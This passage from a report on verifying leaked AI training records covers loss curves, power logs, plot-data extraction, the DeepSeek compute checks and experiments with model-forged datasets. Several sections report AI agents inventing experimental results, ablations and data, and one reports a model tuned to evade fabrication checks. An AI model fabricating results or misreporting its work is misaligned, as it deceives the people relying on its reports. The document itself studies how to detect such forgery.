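The loss can also jump suddenly. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) calls this a loss spike if the loss had been falling normally and doesn't recover for some time. Possible causes include bad data, unstable settings and chips that calculate wrongly without reporting an error. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), such silent errors caused six of the interruptions in Llama 3's training, and Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. In one case at Meta, engineers traced the problem to 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, that had suddenly grown by more than ten million.

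When the loss of OPT-175B diverged, Meta's team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. A log with a loss spike and recovery may therefore also show a change in the learning rate or a return to earlier steps.

The absence of spikes in a loss curve is weak evidence of fabrication, since Meta saw few spikes while training Llama 3 and never had to correct for one. The specimen's smooth curve is also compatible with hundreds of hardware failures, because repeating a few steps after a restart hardly changes the curve. The absence of interruptions in its log is much more suspicious.

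### Power readings

Chips use less power when idle, and in a large run they all go idle together. Meta reports that its data centre's power draw could change by tens of megawatts almost instantly when the chips paused for a checkpoint or when the job started or stopped. As a rule of thumb, a data centre draws twice the rated power of its chips. By that rule, Llama 3's 16,384 H100s needed about 23 megawatts, so the largest swings must have involved nearly all of the equipment. A detailed power log for the specimen should show a sharp drop at every failure, at the same time as the gap in the training log.

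Meta also noticed that training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, because higher temperatures around midday affected the chips' clock speeds. If an alleged log shows this pattern, the slowest hours should fall around midday at the site named on the invoice. Better cooling could hide the effect, so its absence doesn't show that a log is fake.

Inspectors have few public power logs for comparison. One proposal is that publicly funded computing centres record their chips' power, temperature, clock speed and memory use during known jobs and publish the readings. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, where researchers develop the open language model Apertus, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and could provide examples at a useful scale. These readings come from software, so a dishonest operator could alter them or replay old ones. A public archive would help inspectors recognise crude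 forgeries, but forgers could also copy its data to make their records more realistic.

### Recovering data from a plot

A leaked loss curve may come as a plot without the underlying numbers. If the plot is a vector graphic, its file contains the coordinates of every point. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows that these coordinates preserve the data far more precisely than a person can read it off the plot by eye.

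A plotting program turns each value v into a position on the page, a·v + b, where a and b depend on the axis and the size of the plot. It then writes the position with a fixed number of decimal places. To recover v, an inspector estimates a and b from the tick marks and reverses the calculation. Leaving out negligible terms, the error is at most:

Δ/(2·|a|) + ε·(|v| + |b/a|)

Δ is the smallest difference in position that the file can store, and ε is the relative error in the estimates of a and b. The first term is tiny in PDFs from matplotlib, a popular plotting library. Matplotlib writes the positions of separate markers to ten decimal places, enough to recover the original 32-bit number exactly, and the corners of a line to six.

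The second term is usually much larger because tick labels show rounded values. It limits the recovered data to three or four significant figures, an error of 0.001 to 0.01 on a loss axis 10 units long. But this error shifts or stretches the whole curve and leaves its small ups and downs intact, so an inspector can still compare the patterns of two curves very precisely.

Sun and Xiao tested the method on published plots whose data were also available elsewhere. Markers from a plot of the Planck space telescope's measurements matched the official data to about one part in a billion. A line showing atmospheric carbon dioxide matched to 0.05% of the axis range.

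This precision can reveal a copied curve. Suppose two plots share n points and each coordinate carries b bits of information, meaning it could equally well have had any of 2^b values. The chance that all the points match by accident is at most 2^(−2nb), or about 10^−120 for 20 points at 10 bits. In a loss curve, the horizontal positions are just step numbers, so only the loss carries information. Sun and Xiao note that the exponent for such curves is about half as large, which gives about 10^−60 in this example.

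Even that figure overstates the certainty for loss curves, because the curves of related models can be nearly identical after rescaling. The useful information is in the random scatter around the trend. If the scatter is eight times as wide as the precision of the recovered values, each point carries about three bits, and the chance that 20 points all match by coincidence is about 10^−18. A heavily smoothed curve carries much less information. Sun and Xiao exclude such regular data from their test and require all points to match, since single matches occur by chance in a search of many plots.

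If the loss curve in an alleged record matches the published curve of a different model, including the scatter, someone has almost certainly copied it. A match with a published curve of the same model could mean that the record is genuine or that a forger extracted the numbers from the plot.

The method does not work on screenshots, scans and other bitmaps, which store only pixels. Some vector formats also lose precision. A matplotlib PDF preserves about 42 bits of each marker's position, the PostScript version about 19, and a PDF from the standard device in the statistics program R about 14.5. Converting a matplotlib PDF to SVG before reading it discards 10 to 14 bits, so the inspectorate should ask for the original file.

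Sun and Xiao check their results by replotting the recovered data and comparing the drawing instructions with the original's. A match proves that they read the data correctly and that nobody moved the points after the program drew them, but a plot of invented numbers will also match. For the specimen, the recovered points could show how smooth the "smooth" curve is. Losses normally vary a little from step to step because each step uses different text. If the points follow a simple formula to six digits, the formula probably produced them, unless the company smoothed the curve or plotted a prediction.

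### An impossible number in a genuine record

Besiroglu and colleagues also relied on a vector figure to study DeepMind's scaling law, often called the Chinchilla law. They read each training run's compute and model size from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The chart used only 256 colours, so the losses were accurate to about 0.01.

Besides fitting poorly, the published law had a suspiciously precise exponent. DeepMind's team estimated that the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power a, where a = β/(α + β), and gave a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455. From the recovered data, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated an interval about 50 times as wide. The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the published interval would have required about 600,000 runs, 2,500 times the 240 they had recovered. DeepMind's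 team reported just over 400 runs and probably had fewer than 500.

The paper's fitted law was also inconsistent with its training run. The law implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team used 20 for Chinchilla, in line with the paper's two other methods. An inspector who found these problems in a leaked file might well have concluded that someone had invented the results.

The cause was an innocent mistake. The fitting software averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which gave a number so small that the software stopped too early. The team calculated the confidence interval by repeating the fit on many random resamples of the data. Each repeat also stopped close to its starting point, so the results were almost identical and the uncertainty seemed tiny. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this explanation after Besiroglu and colleagues published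 their first version.

In 2026 Sun and Xiao recovered 115 points from another figure in the DeepMind paper, one that plotted the loss on an axis instead of showing it in colour. Their interval was about 0.045 wide, more than 40 times the published width, so imprecise reading of colours could not explain the discrepancy. They could also reproduce the narrow interval by starting every repeated fit from the finished result. The published width alone can't show which mistake the DeepMind team made, but in both explanations the repeated fits barely moved from their starting points.

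Simpler errors are common too. Meta's list of Llama 3 interruptions gives the 148 caused by faulty chips as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The listed percentages therefore add up to only about 95%, and the report's overall share for chip problems should be 64%, not 58.7%. In the sentence that exposed DeepMind's error, Besiroglu and colleagues give 240 × 2,116 as 600,000. The product is 507,840, and the 2,116 should have been 2,500.

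A forger who calculates every figure in a spreadsheet would make none of these mistakes. Before treating an impossible number as a sign of forgery, the inspectorate should therefore look for an ordinary error that would produce it and ask the source how it was calculated.

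## Experiments with data invented by language models

A consistency check is useful only if forged records fail it more often than genuine ones. Measuring both failure rates requires an experiment whose organisers know which records are forged.

### Forged logs of small training runs

The closest thing to a direct test is in *SciCheck*, a paper on a system for checking scientific work. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) carried out 2,700 small training runs. A quarter were honest, and in the rest they corrupted the training or invented part of the log. Each log listed 15 or 16 statistics for every step, such as the loss and the size of the gradient, which the software uses to adjust the parameters.

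To forge a log, the researchers trained a model for only 50%, 70% or 90% of the planned steps. They filled in the rest of the log by copying the statistics from the last genuine pass through the data and adding a little random noise. Three detection programs, trained on statistics from an honest run, then scored the logs. Given one honest and one forged log, they rated the forged one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The programs could detect other problems. For example, one almost always detected corrupted training data in two of the three types of model.

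Repeating parts of the training worked much better. The trainer had to save checkpoints, and a checker picked ten stretches of 50 steps at random, ran them again and compared the results. If a share s of the run is invented, the chance that all k picks land on genuine stretches is at most:

(1 − s)^k

If one-tenth of a run is invented, the chance that ten random picks all miss the invented part is 0.9^10, or 35%. In the experiment, between 31% and 49% of such forgeries got through, depending on the type of model. When three-tenths of the run was invented, 2% to 4% got through, and when half was invented, none did. The reruns caused no false alarms for two types of model. The third had a false-alarm rate of about 3%, because chips don't always repeat a calculation exactly.

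*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, a 2023 paper, had already proposed looking for outliers in the loss and, as a final test, retraining the suspicious segments. An inspectorate with a leaked folder usually has no checkpoints, so it can't retrain them and must rely on the kind of evidence that worked barely better than guessing.

However, the forger in this experiment had at least half of a genuine run to copy from, which most forgers would lack. The models had at most about 500,000 parameters, a millionth of the number in the specimen. The detection programs checked only for unusual statistics and didn't compare the log with chips, electricity or bills, so the experiment provides little evidence about the checks that the specimen fails.

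No published experiment seems to have given experts a mixture of genuine and AI-written records of large training runs. The closest experiments are in medical research, where researchers have used language models to invent whole tables of patient data for statisticians to examine. In such a table, as in a training record, every figure can look normal on its own even when the relationships between figures are wrong.

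### An invented eye-surgery trial

In 2023 the Italian researchers Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to invent a clinical trial in which one kind of cornea transplant looked better than another. The model produced data on 300 patients. In a real trial with 77 patients, the two operations had given similar results.

The journal Nature asked the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu to screen the data. According to Nature's report, reprinted by AIScholar as *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023), many patients' names did not fit their recorded sex, and far too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Neither vision measurements nor eye scans from before surgery correlated with those taken afterward.

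The missing correlation is like a training run whose chip and token figures are inconsistent. Both measurements describe the same patient, so someone with unusually poor vision before the operation should tend to have below-average vision afterwards. GPT-4 produced plausible values for each column but didn't link them. The specimen's forger made the same mistake, which shows up only in the 88% utilisation.

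Another researcher, Matthias Wjst, used a short script to find seven flaws in the same data, as he described in Science Surf's *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* No values were missing, which he considers impossible in a real trial, and surgeons had supposedly performed planned operations at weekends. But he disagreed with Wilkinson and Lu about one of their main findings, because he did not expect vision before and after surgery to be strongly correlated. He also wrote that a genuine dataset would have been very helpful for comparison.

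There is less room for such disagreement about chips and tokens, because an equation connects them and the usual range of utilisation is known. Estimating how many hardware failures to expect, or what shape a loss curve should have, depends more on experience with real runs, so inspectors would need genuine records for comparison there too.

### Datasets designed to pass the tests

Wilkinson was not very worried about AI. He told Isaac Hanson in *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge* that every GPT dataset he had examined would fail even modest scrutiny, and that most fraudsters don't know enough to ask for a better one. Taloni thought forgers would find the flaws and fix them with further prompts.

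He then tested this with a larger team that included Wjst. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) first had the standard version of GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. Of 304 tests on these datasets, 103 (33.9%) found signs of fabrication. Common flaws included names that didn't match the patient's gender, weekend visits, wrongly calculated ages and almost no correlation between variables.

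The team used these results to give a customised version of GPT-4o detailed instructions for evading the checks, and it produced 12 new datasets. This time only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found signs of fabrication. Four datasets passed as authentic, but eight still failed. Most of the eight must have failed narrowly, since all 12 datasets together had only 14 flaws, compared with almost nine per dataset before.

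Genuine data might not have done much better. A statistical test with the usual 5% threshold flags about one genuine result in twenty by chance, or about 15 out of 304. Not all of the team's tests were of this kind, but interpreting their results still requires a false-alarm rate. The study appears to have included no genuine datasets, so it doesn't provide one.

This also leaves unknown how strongly a pass suggests that a dataset is genuine. If every genuine dataset would pass, a pass would be three times as likely for a genuine dataset as for one of the improved forgeries, a likelihood ratio of 3. If only half would pass, the ratio would be 1.5. These figures are rough because they rest on only 12 forgeries, four of which passed, so the true pass rate of such forgeries could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%.

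The same team forged and examined the data, so the forgers knew the tests unusually well and the examiners knew that every dataset was fake. GPT-4o is also old by 2026 standards, and a newer model might have followed the instructions better.

A close statistical match with real data does not prove that a dataset is authentic. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o summary statistics from a real surgical database, and it generated data that closely matched them. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues that such a match is necessary but not sufficient, because a vast number of datasets share the same statistics and only a tiny fraction of them could come from a real physical process. Checks based on how the process works, such as how much computation a chip can do in an hour, should therefore be harder to pass by imitating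 real data.

### Invented results in research papers

Language models also invent results when nobody asks them to. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and run code, produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. The paper separates fabrication from misattribution, in which an agent reports a real result from one experiment as the result of another. If a company lets agents write up its training runs, a genuine internal report could contain either error and so fail a consistency check.

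In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), when an AI reviewer criticized a paper for lacking ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes), the writing agent often invented some, and the paper's score went up. Telling the agent not to invent data didn't reliably stop it unless it also had enough real results. An inspectorate that asks a source for missing logs should therefore not put much trust in them just because they arrive quickly.

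In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers without running any experiments. Three other OpenAI models reviewed them, using a pass mark set to match a real conference that accepted about 32% of submissions. Papers that claimed extraordinary improvements did best, with 67% accepted, or 82% with a slightly lower pass mark.

The researchers then mixed 50 of the invented papers with 50 real submissions and asked the models to identify fabrication. The table shows four of the six combinations of model and task. In the other two, the models caught none of the invented papers.

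| Reviewer and task | Invented papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Likelihood ratio of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, full review with fabrication check | 81.6% | 44.9% | 0.55 |
| o3, fabrication check only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 0.86 |
| o4-mini, fabrication check only | 64.0% | 74.0% | 1.16 |
| GPT-4.1, fabrication check only | 24.0% | 12.0% | 0.50 |

Even the best of these warnings was only twice as common for invented papers as for real ones, and o4-mini flagged real papers more often than invented ones. These models are now outdated, and they saw only the finished papers, but agents in a newer test mostly failed too. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) gave them a manuscript with fake data in which all the results ended in the same digits. Only Claude Opus 4.7 in the program Claude Code noticed. The same model missed the pattern in a different program, so the result depended on more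 than the model's ability.

Fuller records can help a reviewer. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, used a language model to check research by AI agents for faulty methods, such as reporting only the most favourable results. The model was right 51% of the time with only the paper and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well. These logs were genuine, but a forger would supply invented ones.

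Simple arithmetic also exposes some invented results. The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is possible for the number of people in a study. If 20 patients give whole-number scores, the average can't be 3.47, because every possible average is a multiple of 0.05. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) warns that such tools were not designed for papers that a language model has written entirely, including the tables. If a model generates 20 whole-number scores and then uses a program to average them, the average will pass the GRIM test.

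### A blind test for training records

Experiments with images have tested reviewers on both genuine and forged items, which has not yet been done with training records. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, showed 24 researchers with doctorates 52 genuine laboratory images and 52 that an OpenAI model had altered to reverse the result. On average, the researchers flagged 38.5% of the altered images and 38.5% of the genuine ones, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was no evidence that an image had been altered. If the test had included only altered images, the researchers would have appeared able to detect more than a third of them.

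A similar experiment on training records would need genuine, unpublished logs, configuration files and invoices, because experts might recognise public ones. Companies or public computing centres could supply them. The records should include the complications that cause false alarms, such as mixed number formats, hardware changes and ordinary arithmetic mistakes.

Several groups of forgers would then use the same language models to produce fake folders. One group would know nothing about consistency checks, and another would have the full list of checks and a spreadsheet. A third could alter a genuine log, as in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. Language models make such alterations easy. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* reports that models such as Google's Gemini wrote code within minutes to smooth the curves from long-term battery tests, and raised no ethical objection.

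The examiners should be independent of the forgers and not know how many records are fake. Some should not know that there are any. *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, from Neuroscience News, describes a study in which only 41% of 17 radiologists noticed anything unusual about AI-generated X-rays when nobody had warned them. After a warning, they identified the fakes with 75% accuracy. Some examiners should work without the list of checks, to show how much the checks add to ordinary expertise.

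The number of genuine records limits how low a false-alarm rate such an experiment could establish. If the examiners clear all n genuine records, the 95% upper confidence limit on their false-alarm rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. That limit is about 10% for 30 records, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. Asking ten experts to judge the same 30 records doesn't remove the need for more records, because one confusing record can mislead all of them. Few organisations have completed even 30 runs of the specimen's size, so most of the genuine records would have to come from smaller runs, which have fewer hardware failures and simpler bills.

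## Training claims that outsiders have tested

Developers sometimes publish enough figures about a training run for outsiders to check them. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek published the figures itself, so their authenticity was not in question and outsiders disputed only their accuracy.

### The claim and its critics

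DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek said it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. By its account, the full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

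Doubts spread in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek was using 50,000 H100s, which US export rules barred Nvidia from selling to China. heise's *DeepSeek* suggests that he may have confused the chip types, since analysts at SemiAnalysis had estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, most of them variants made for China.

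Other sceptics thought the model was too good for the computation DeepSeek reported. Meta had used about twice as much to train Llama 3 70B, which did much worse on benchmarks. DeepSeek also had a motive to understate its computation. Interconnects warned readers to remember how important the story of low compute was to the company's reporting.

### Epoch AI's check

Epoch AI reviewed DeepSeek's figures in January 2025 and found it implausible that the company had misreported them. The model's size was the easiest figure to confirm because DeepSeek had published the model. Its configuration file lists 58 layers with 256 experts each, and every expert consists of three matrices of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers. The experts therefore contain about 654 billion parameters, which leaves 17 billion of the reported 671 billion for the rest of the model.

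The same file supports the number of active parameters. Each token passes through 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, which amounts to 20.4 billion parameters across all layers. Adding the 17 billion that every token uses gives about 37 billion.

The other inputs came from DeepSeek's paper. The table follows Epoch AI's calculation step by step.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours per trillion tokens | 2,048 chips × 3.7 days × 24 | 182,000 (DeepSeek gives 180,000) |
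| GPU-hours for all the text | 14.8 × 180,000 | 2.66 million |
| Rent | 2.66 million × $2 | $5.3 million |
| Duration | 14.8 × 3.7 days | 55 days |
| Computation needed | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Most the chips could have done | 2.66 million × 3,600 × 1.5 × 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Utilisation | 3.3 × 10^24 / 1.4 × 10^25 | 23% |

The remaining 4% of the reported GPU-hours went to later stages of training.

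The first four rows show only that DeepSeek's arithmetic is correct. The paper's total for the main stage, 2,664,000 GPU-hours, is exactly 14.8 trillion tokens times 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion, so DeepSeek probably calculated it from the average speed instead of adding up recorded hours. If so, the total may leave out time lost to failures. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a run of this size would have had about 53 failures.

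The last three rows are a stronger test because they compare DeepSeek's figures with what the chips can do. A utilisation of 23% is near the bottom of the usual 20% to 60% range. If DeepSeek had hidden some of its GPU-hours, the calculated utilisation would have been too high. Epoch AI therefore thought the real puzzle was why the run had been so expensive.

### A wrong assumption that changed little

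Epoch AI didn't know which version of the H800 DeepSeek used, so it assumed the slower PCIe version. DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), published four months later, describes the chips as the SXM version, which can do about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. With that figure, utilisation drops from 23% to 17%, slightly below the usual range. The conclusion stays the same, because the chips had even more spare capacity than Epoch AI thought.

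The number format affects the utilisation estimate more than the chip version does. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for many of the matrix multiplications and 16-bit for other parts. The run's utilisation is 17% measured against the 8-bit peak and 35% against the 16-bit peak, so a checker could defend any figure in that range.

Comparing DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B avoids having to choose a number format. By the simple formula, both training runs did about 1.23 × 10^18 FLOP of useful work per GPU-hour. DeepSeek therefore claimed no more work per chip than Meta, even though its 8-bit arithmetic should have been faster. V3 needed far fewer GPU-hours because it uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Meta's model uses 405 billion.

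An outsider could have estimated the cost even without knowing the GPU-hours. In later work on AI companies' spending, Epoch AI rearranges the hardware formula to calculate a run's cost from its FLOP. For V3, assuming 20% to 60% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic and a price of $2 per GPU-hour, this gives $3.1 million to $9.2 million. DeepSeek reported $5.3 million for the main stage, well within this range.

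The sceptics' alternative, a training run on 50,000 H100s, fits the published model badly. If those chips had spent 55 days training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, their utilisation would have been 0.7%. To keep them as busy as DeepSeek says its own chips were, the company would have needed about 360 trillion tokens. Wang's number could still be a fair estimate of the chips DeepSeek had access to, since a company can own many chips it doesn't use for a particular run.

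The check cannot show which chips DeepSeek used, which was the legally important question. The H800 and H100 calculate equally fast, so swapping one for the other would not change any row of the table. According to a Reuters story carried by CTV News, US officials said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the export ban, and Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

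### Why the chips were often waiting

Low utilisation is more believable if something in the run explains it. Epoch AI attributed DeepSeek's low utilisation to communication, since DeepSeek had spread the experts over many chips and nearly every token had to travel between chips on its way into and out of each layer.

To estimate the traffic, Epoch AI assumed that each token sends a list of 7,168 numbers, at two bytes each, to 8 experts in each of 58 layers, or about 10^20 bytes for 14.8 trillion tokens. InfiniBand, the network between servers, can deliver about 50 gigabytes per second to each chip, so 2,048 chips would need more than 11 days to receive the data. This covers only the trip to the experts in the forward pass. With the return trip and the backward pass, communication alone could easily take longer than the whole 55-day run.

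DeepSeek avoided this by reducing the traffic and by sending data while the chips were calculating. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* supplies details that can replace some of Epoch AI's assumptions:

- The chips sent data to the experts in 8-bit format, which halved the volume.
- The software limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crossed InfiniBand once per server, and faster links inside the server passed it on.
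- The network delivered about 40 gigabytes per second in practice, instead of 50.

With these figures, the trip that Epoch AI put at 11 days takes at most three and a half. The return trip took longer because it used more precise numbers. The communication now fits into 55 days, but up to 20 of each chip's processing units were handling network traffic instead of training the model.

DeepSeek's explanation therefore predicts an effect of the right size as well as the right direction. A forger who invented a utilisation of 17% would also have to describe a network and a way of distributing the model that made the figure plausible. However, these details also came from DeepSeek, and nobody outside the company has measured the network traffic.

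### Good results from little computation

The hardware figures are consistent, but that doesn't explain how V3 performed so well with so little compute. Epoch AI attributed V3's performance mainly to better methods. Llama 3 70B lacked many of V3's design improvements, and DeepSeek may also have had better data. In a later article on companies with little compute, Epoch AI still described DeepSeek as close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.

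Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also credited DeepSeek with technical advances, but they believed some of its training data came from OpenAI's models. Training on another company's output could save a developer some of the work of discovering how to answer well, and the developer's GPU-hours would not include the other company's computation.

DeepSeek addressed this in the supplement to its September 2025 *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It said that V3's base model had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not added such text deliberately. Outsiders can't verify this account without the training data. The compute formula doesn't help, because a token takes the same amount of compute to process whoever wrote it.

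### What the $5.6 million left out

SemiAnalysis argued that people had mistaken the $6 million in the headlines for the full cost of DeepSeek's V3, when it was only one part. It estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent well over $500 million on hardware. It also took a team several months to develop one of V3's main innovations, a more compact way of storing earlier text in memory.

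This criticism is right about what the model cost to develop, but it doesn't contradict DeepSeek's paper. As heise notes, DeepSeek states in the paper that the sum covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. The $2 rent was hypothetical, since DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres.

The hardware estimates are also compatible. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s, and the V3 run would have used a fifth of them. The companies shared their chips, kept them in several places, and used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. So an inspector who found invoices for 10,000 chips could not conclude that the log listing 2,048 was false.

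Later evidence allows outsiders to test one inference that SemiAnalysis made. The first version of the R1 paper gave no figure for compute, and SemiAnalysis argued that DeepSeek had left it out because it would have revealed more chips than the company admitted to having. heise also doubted that DeepSeek had trained R1 in a small data centre. The figures DeepSeek later published describe a cluster of 512 H800s, a quarter the size of the one used for V3. If those figures are true, SemiAnalysis read too much into the omission.

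SemiAnalysis was right on another point. It had written that High-Flyer bought 10,000 of the older A100 chips in 2021, before the export restrictions. In the Nature supplement, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s and had used them for preparatory experiments on a smaller model, but it didn't say how many it had.

### Scoring an outside estimate

Epoch AI also estimated the cost of turning V3 into R1, about which DeepSeek had published much less. Most of the work was reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, and the first stage of this produced an intermediate model called R1-Zero. Epoch AI read the number of training steps and the average answer length from charts. It took the number of answers per step from an earlier DeepSeek project, and warned that this number was the largest source of uncertainty.

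Epoch AI estimated that the whole R1 stage cost about $1 million, and thought this was equally likely to be too high or too low. DeepSeek later reported $294,000, so the estimate was about 3.4 times the reported figure. The revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the settings that Epoch AI had to guess.

| | Epoch AI, January 2025 | DeepSeek's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps for R1-Zero | About 8,000 | 10,400 |
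| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Chips | 2,048 | 512 |
| Time for R1-Zero | 7 to 8 days | 8¼ days |
| Cost of R1-Zero | About $1 million | $202,000 |
| Cost of all R1 training | About $1 million | $294,000 |

Epoch AI assumed about 100 times too many answers in estimating the cost of training R1-Zero. Its estimate was only five times too high because it also overestimated chip utilisation, which offset most of the first error. It expected utilisation to be about the same as in V3's main training and considered even 5% unrealistically low. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumed, DeepSeek's later figures imply utilisation of only about 1%.

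Reinforcement learning wastes far more chip time than ordinary training, so an inspector who knew only the usual range would be too suspicious of the 1% figure. The model writes an answer one token at a time, and the chips may have to wait for the longest answer to finish. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers in each round and used them for 16 training steps. The whole run took 198 hours and had 650 rounds, or about 18 minutes per round.

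DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens for most of the run and to twice that after step 8,200. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek served R1 to customers at about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, a maximum-length answer takes 11 minutes under the first limit and 22 under the second, so waiting for a few very long answers could explain most of the 18 minutes. The speed may have been different during training, but this rough calculation makes the low utilisation much less surprising.

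Epoch AI had also checked its $1 million estimate against DeepSeek's prices. It multiplied the two trillion tokens it thought the model had generated by the price customers paid, and got $2.2 million at the full price or $600,000 at a discount. This seemed to support the estimate, but both methods relied on the same wrong number of answers.

### Eighty hours and $294,000

Press reports about the new figures seemed inconsistent. The Reuters story on CTV News reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 for a total of 80 hours on 512 H800s, at a cost of $294,000. That is 40,960 GPU-hours at $7.18 each, more than three times the $2 rate that DeepSeek used for V3. An inspector with only the news story might have suspected that someone had invented the numbers.

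The breakdown in the Nature supplement resolves the problem.

| Stage | Hours on 512 chips | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | Not stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The 80 hours cover only the last stage, while the cost covers all three. DeepSeek added to the confusion by describing the 80 hours as the training of "DeepSeek-R1", which is also the name of the whole project. The same sentence equates 80 hours with "about 4 days", although it is three days and eight hours. The GPU-hours match 80 hours, so "about 4 days" looks like careless rounding.

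The table's $294,000 total counts only H800 hours, so it excludes the preparatory work on A100s. It also excludes the training of V3, the base model for R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the $294,000 comes on top of about $6 million for V3. DeepSeek's official figures for V3 and R1 add up to $5.87 million, close to the $6 million that Epoch AI had estimated in January. Most of that agreement comes from V3, for which Epoch AI could use DeepSeek's published GPU-hours.

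The R1 figures are weaker evidence than the V3 figures. DeepSeek published the V3 figures before the controversy, but it released the R1 figures eight months after outsiders had shown how they would check them. That gave it time to adjust the numbers to pass those checks, though nothing in the breakdown suggests that it did. No outsider has published an inspection of either run's logs.

### How many public claims can be checked

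DeepSeek disclosed far more than most developers do. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, audited 61 claims about the performance, safety and reliability of AI models, drawn from 16 public documents by 12 developers. A reader could directly verify 21% of them, or about 13 claims, using only the information released with each claim. For the others, the most common obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to what a reader would need to repeat the evaluation.

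Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger audit at the same conference, used a looser standard. It covered 412 claims from 68 model cards (the short descriptions that developers publish with their models) and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

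Neither audit was about training compute, so the percentages can't be applied directly to figures like DeepSeek's, but the obstacles are similar. Ambiguous wording made 80 hours look like the length of the entire R1 training, and an incomplete description led Epoch AI to assume a hundred times too many answers. By Chaudhury's standard, a reader could verify V3's size directly from the published model, but not the number of tokens, chips or hours.

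## The leaked Iranian bomb graph of 2012

On 27 November 2012 the Associated Press (AP) published a graph that supposedly came from Iranian scientists who had simulated a nuclear explosion. According to CBS News' *AP: Diagram suggests Iran working on nuclear bomb*, the leakers were officials of a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme, who wanted to strengthen the case for stopping it. This case is closer to the inspectorate's situation than DeepSeek's, where nobody doubted the source of the figures, because anonymous officials leaked the document and its alleged author denied doing the work it described.

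The graph had a caption in Farsi and appeared to show a bomb with a yield of 50 kilotons (equivalent to 50,000 tons of TNT), more than three times that of the Hiroshima bomb. David Albright, who heads a Washington research group on nuclear weapons, told AP that the graph looked genuine, although he thought the yield was too big for a country's first bomb.

The next day two physicists at the Monterey Institute, Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the graph was internally inconsistent.

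### Energy, power and the area under a curve

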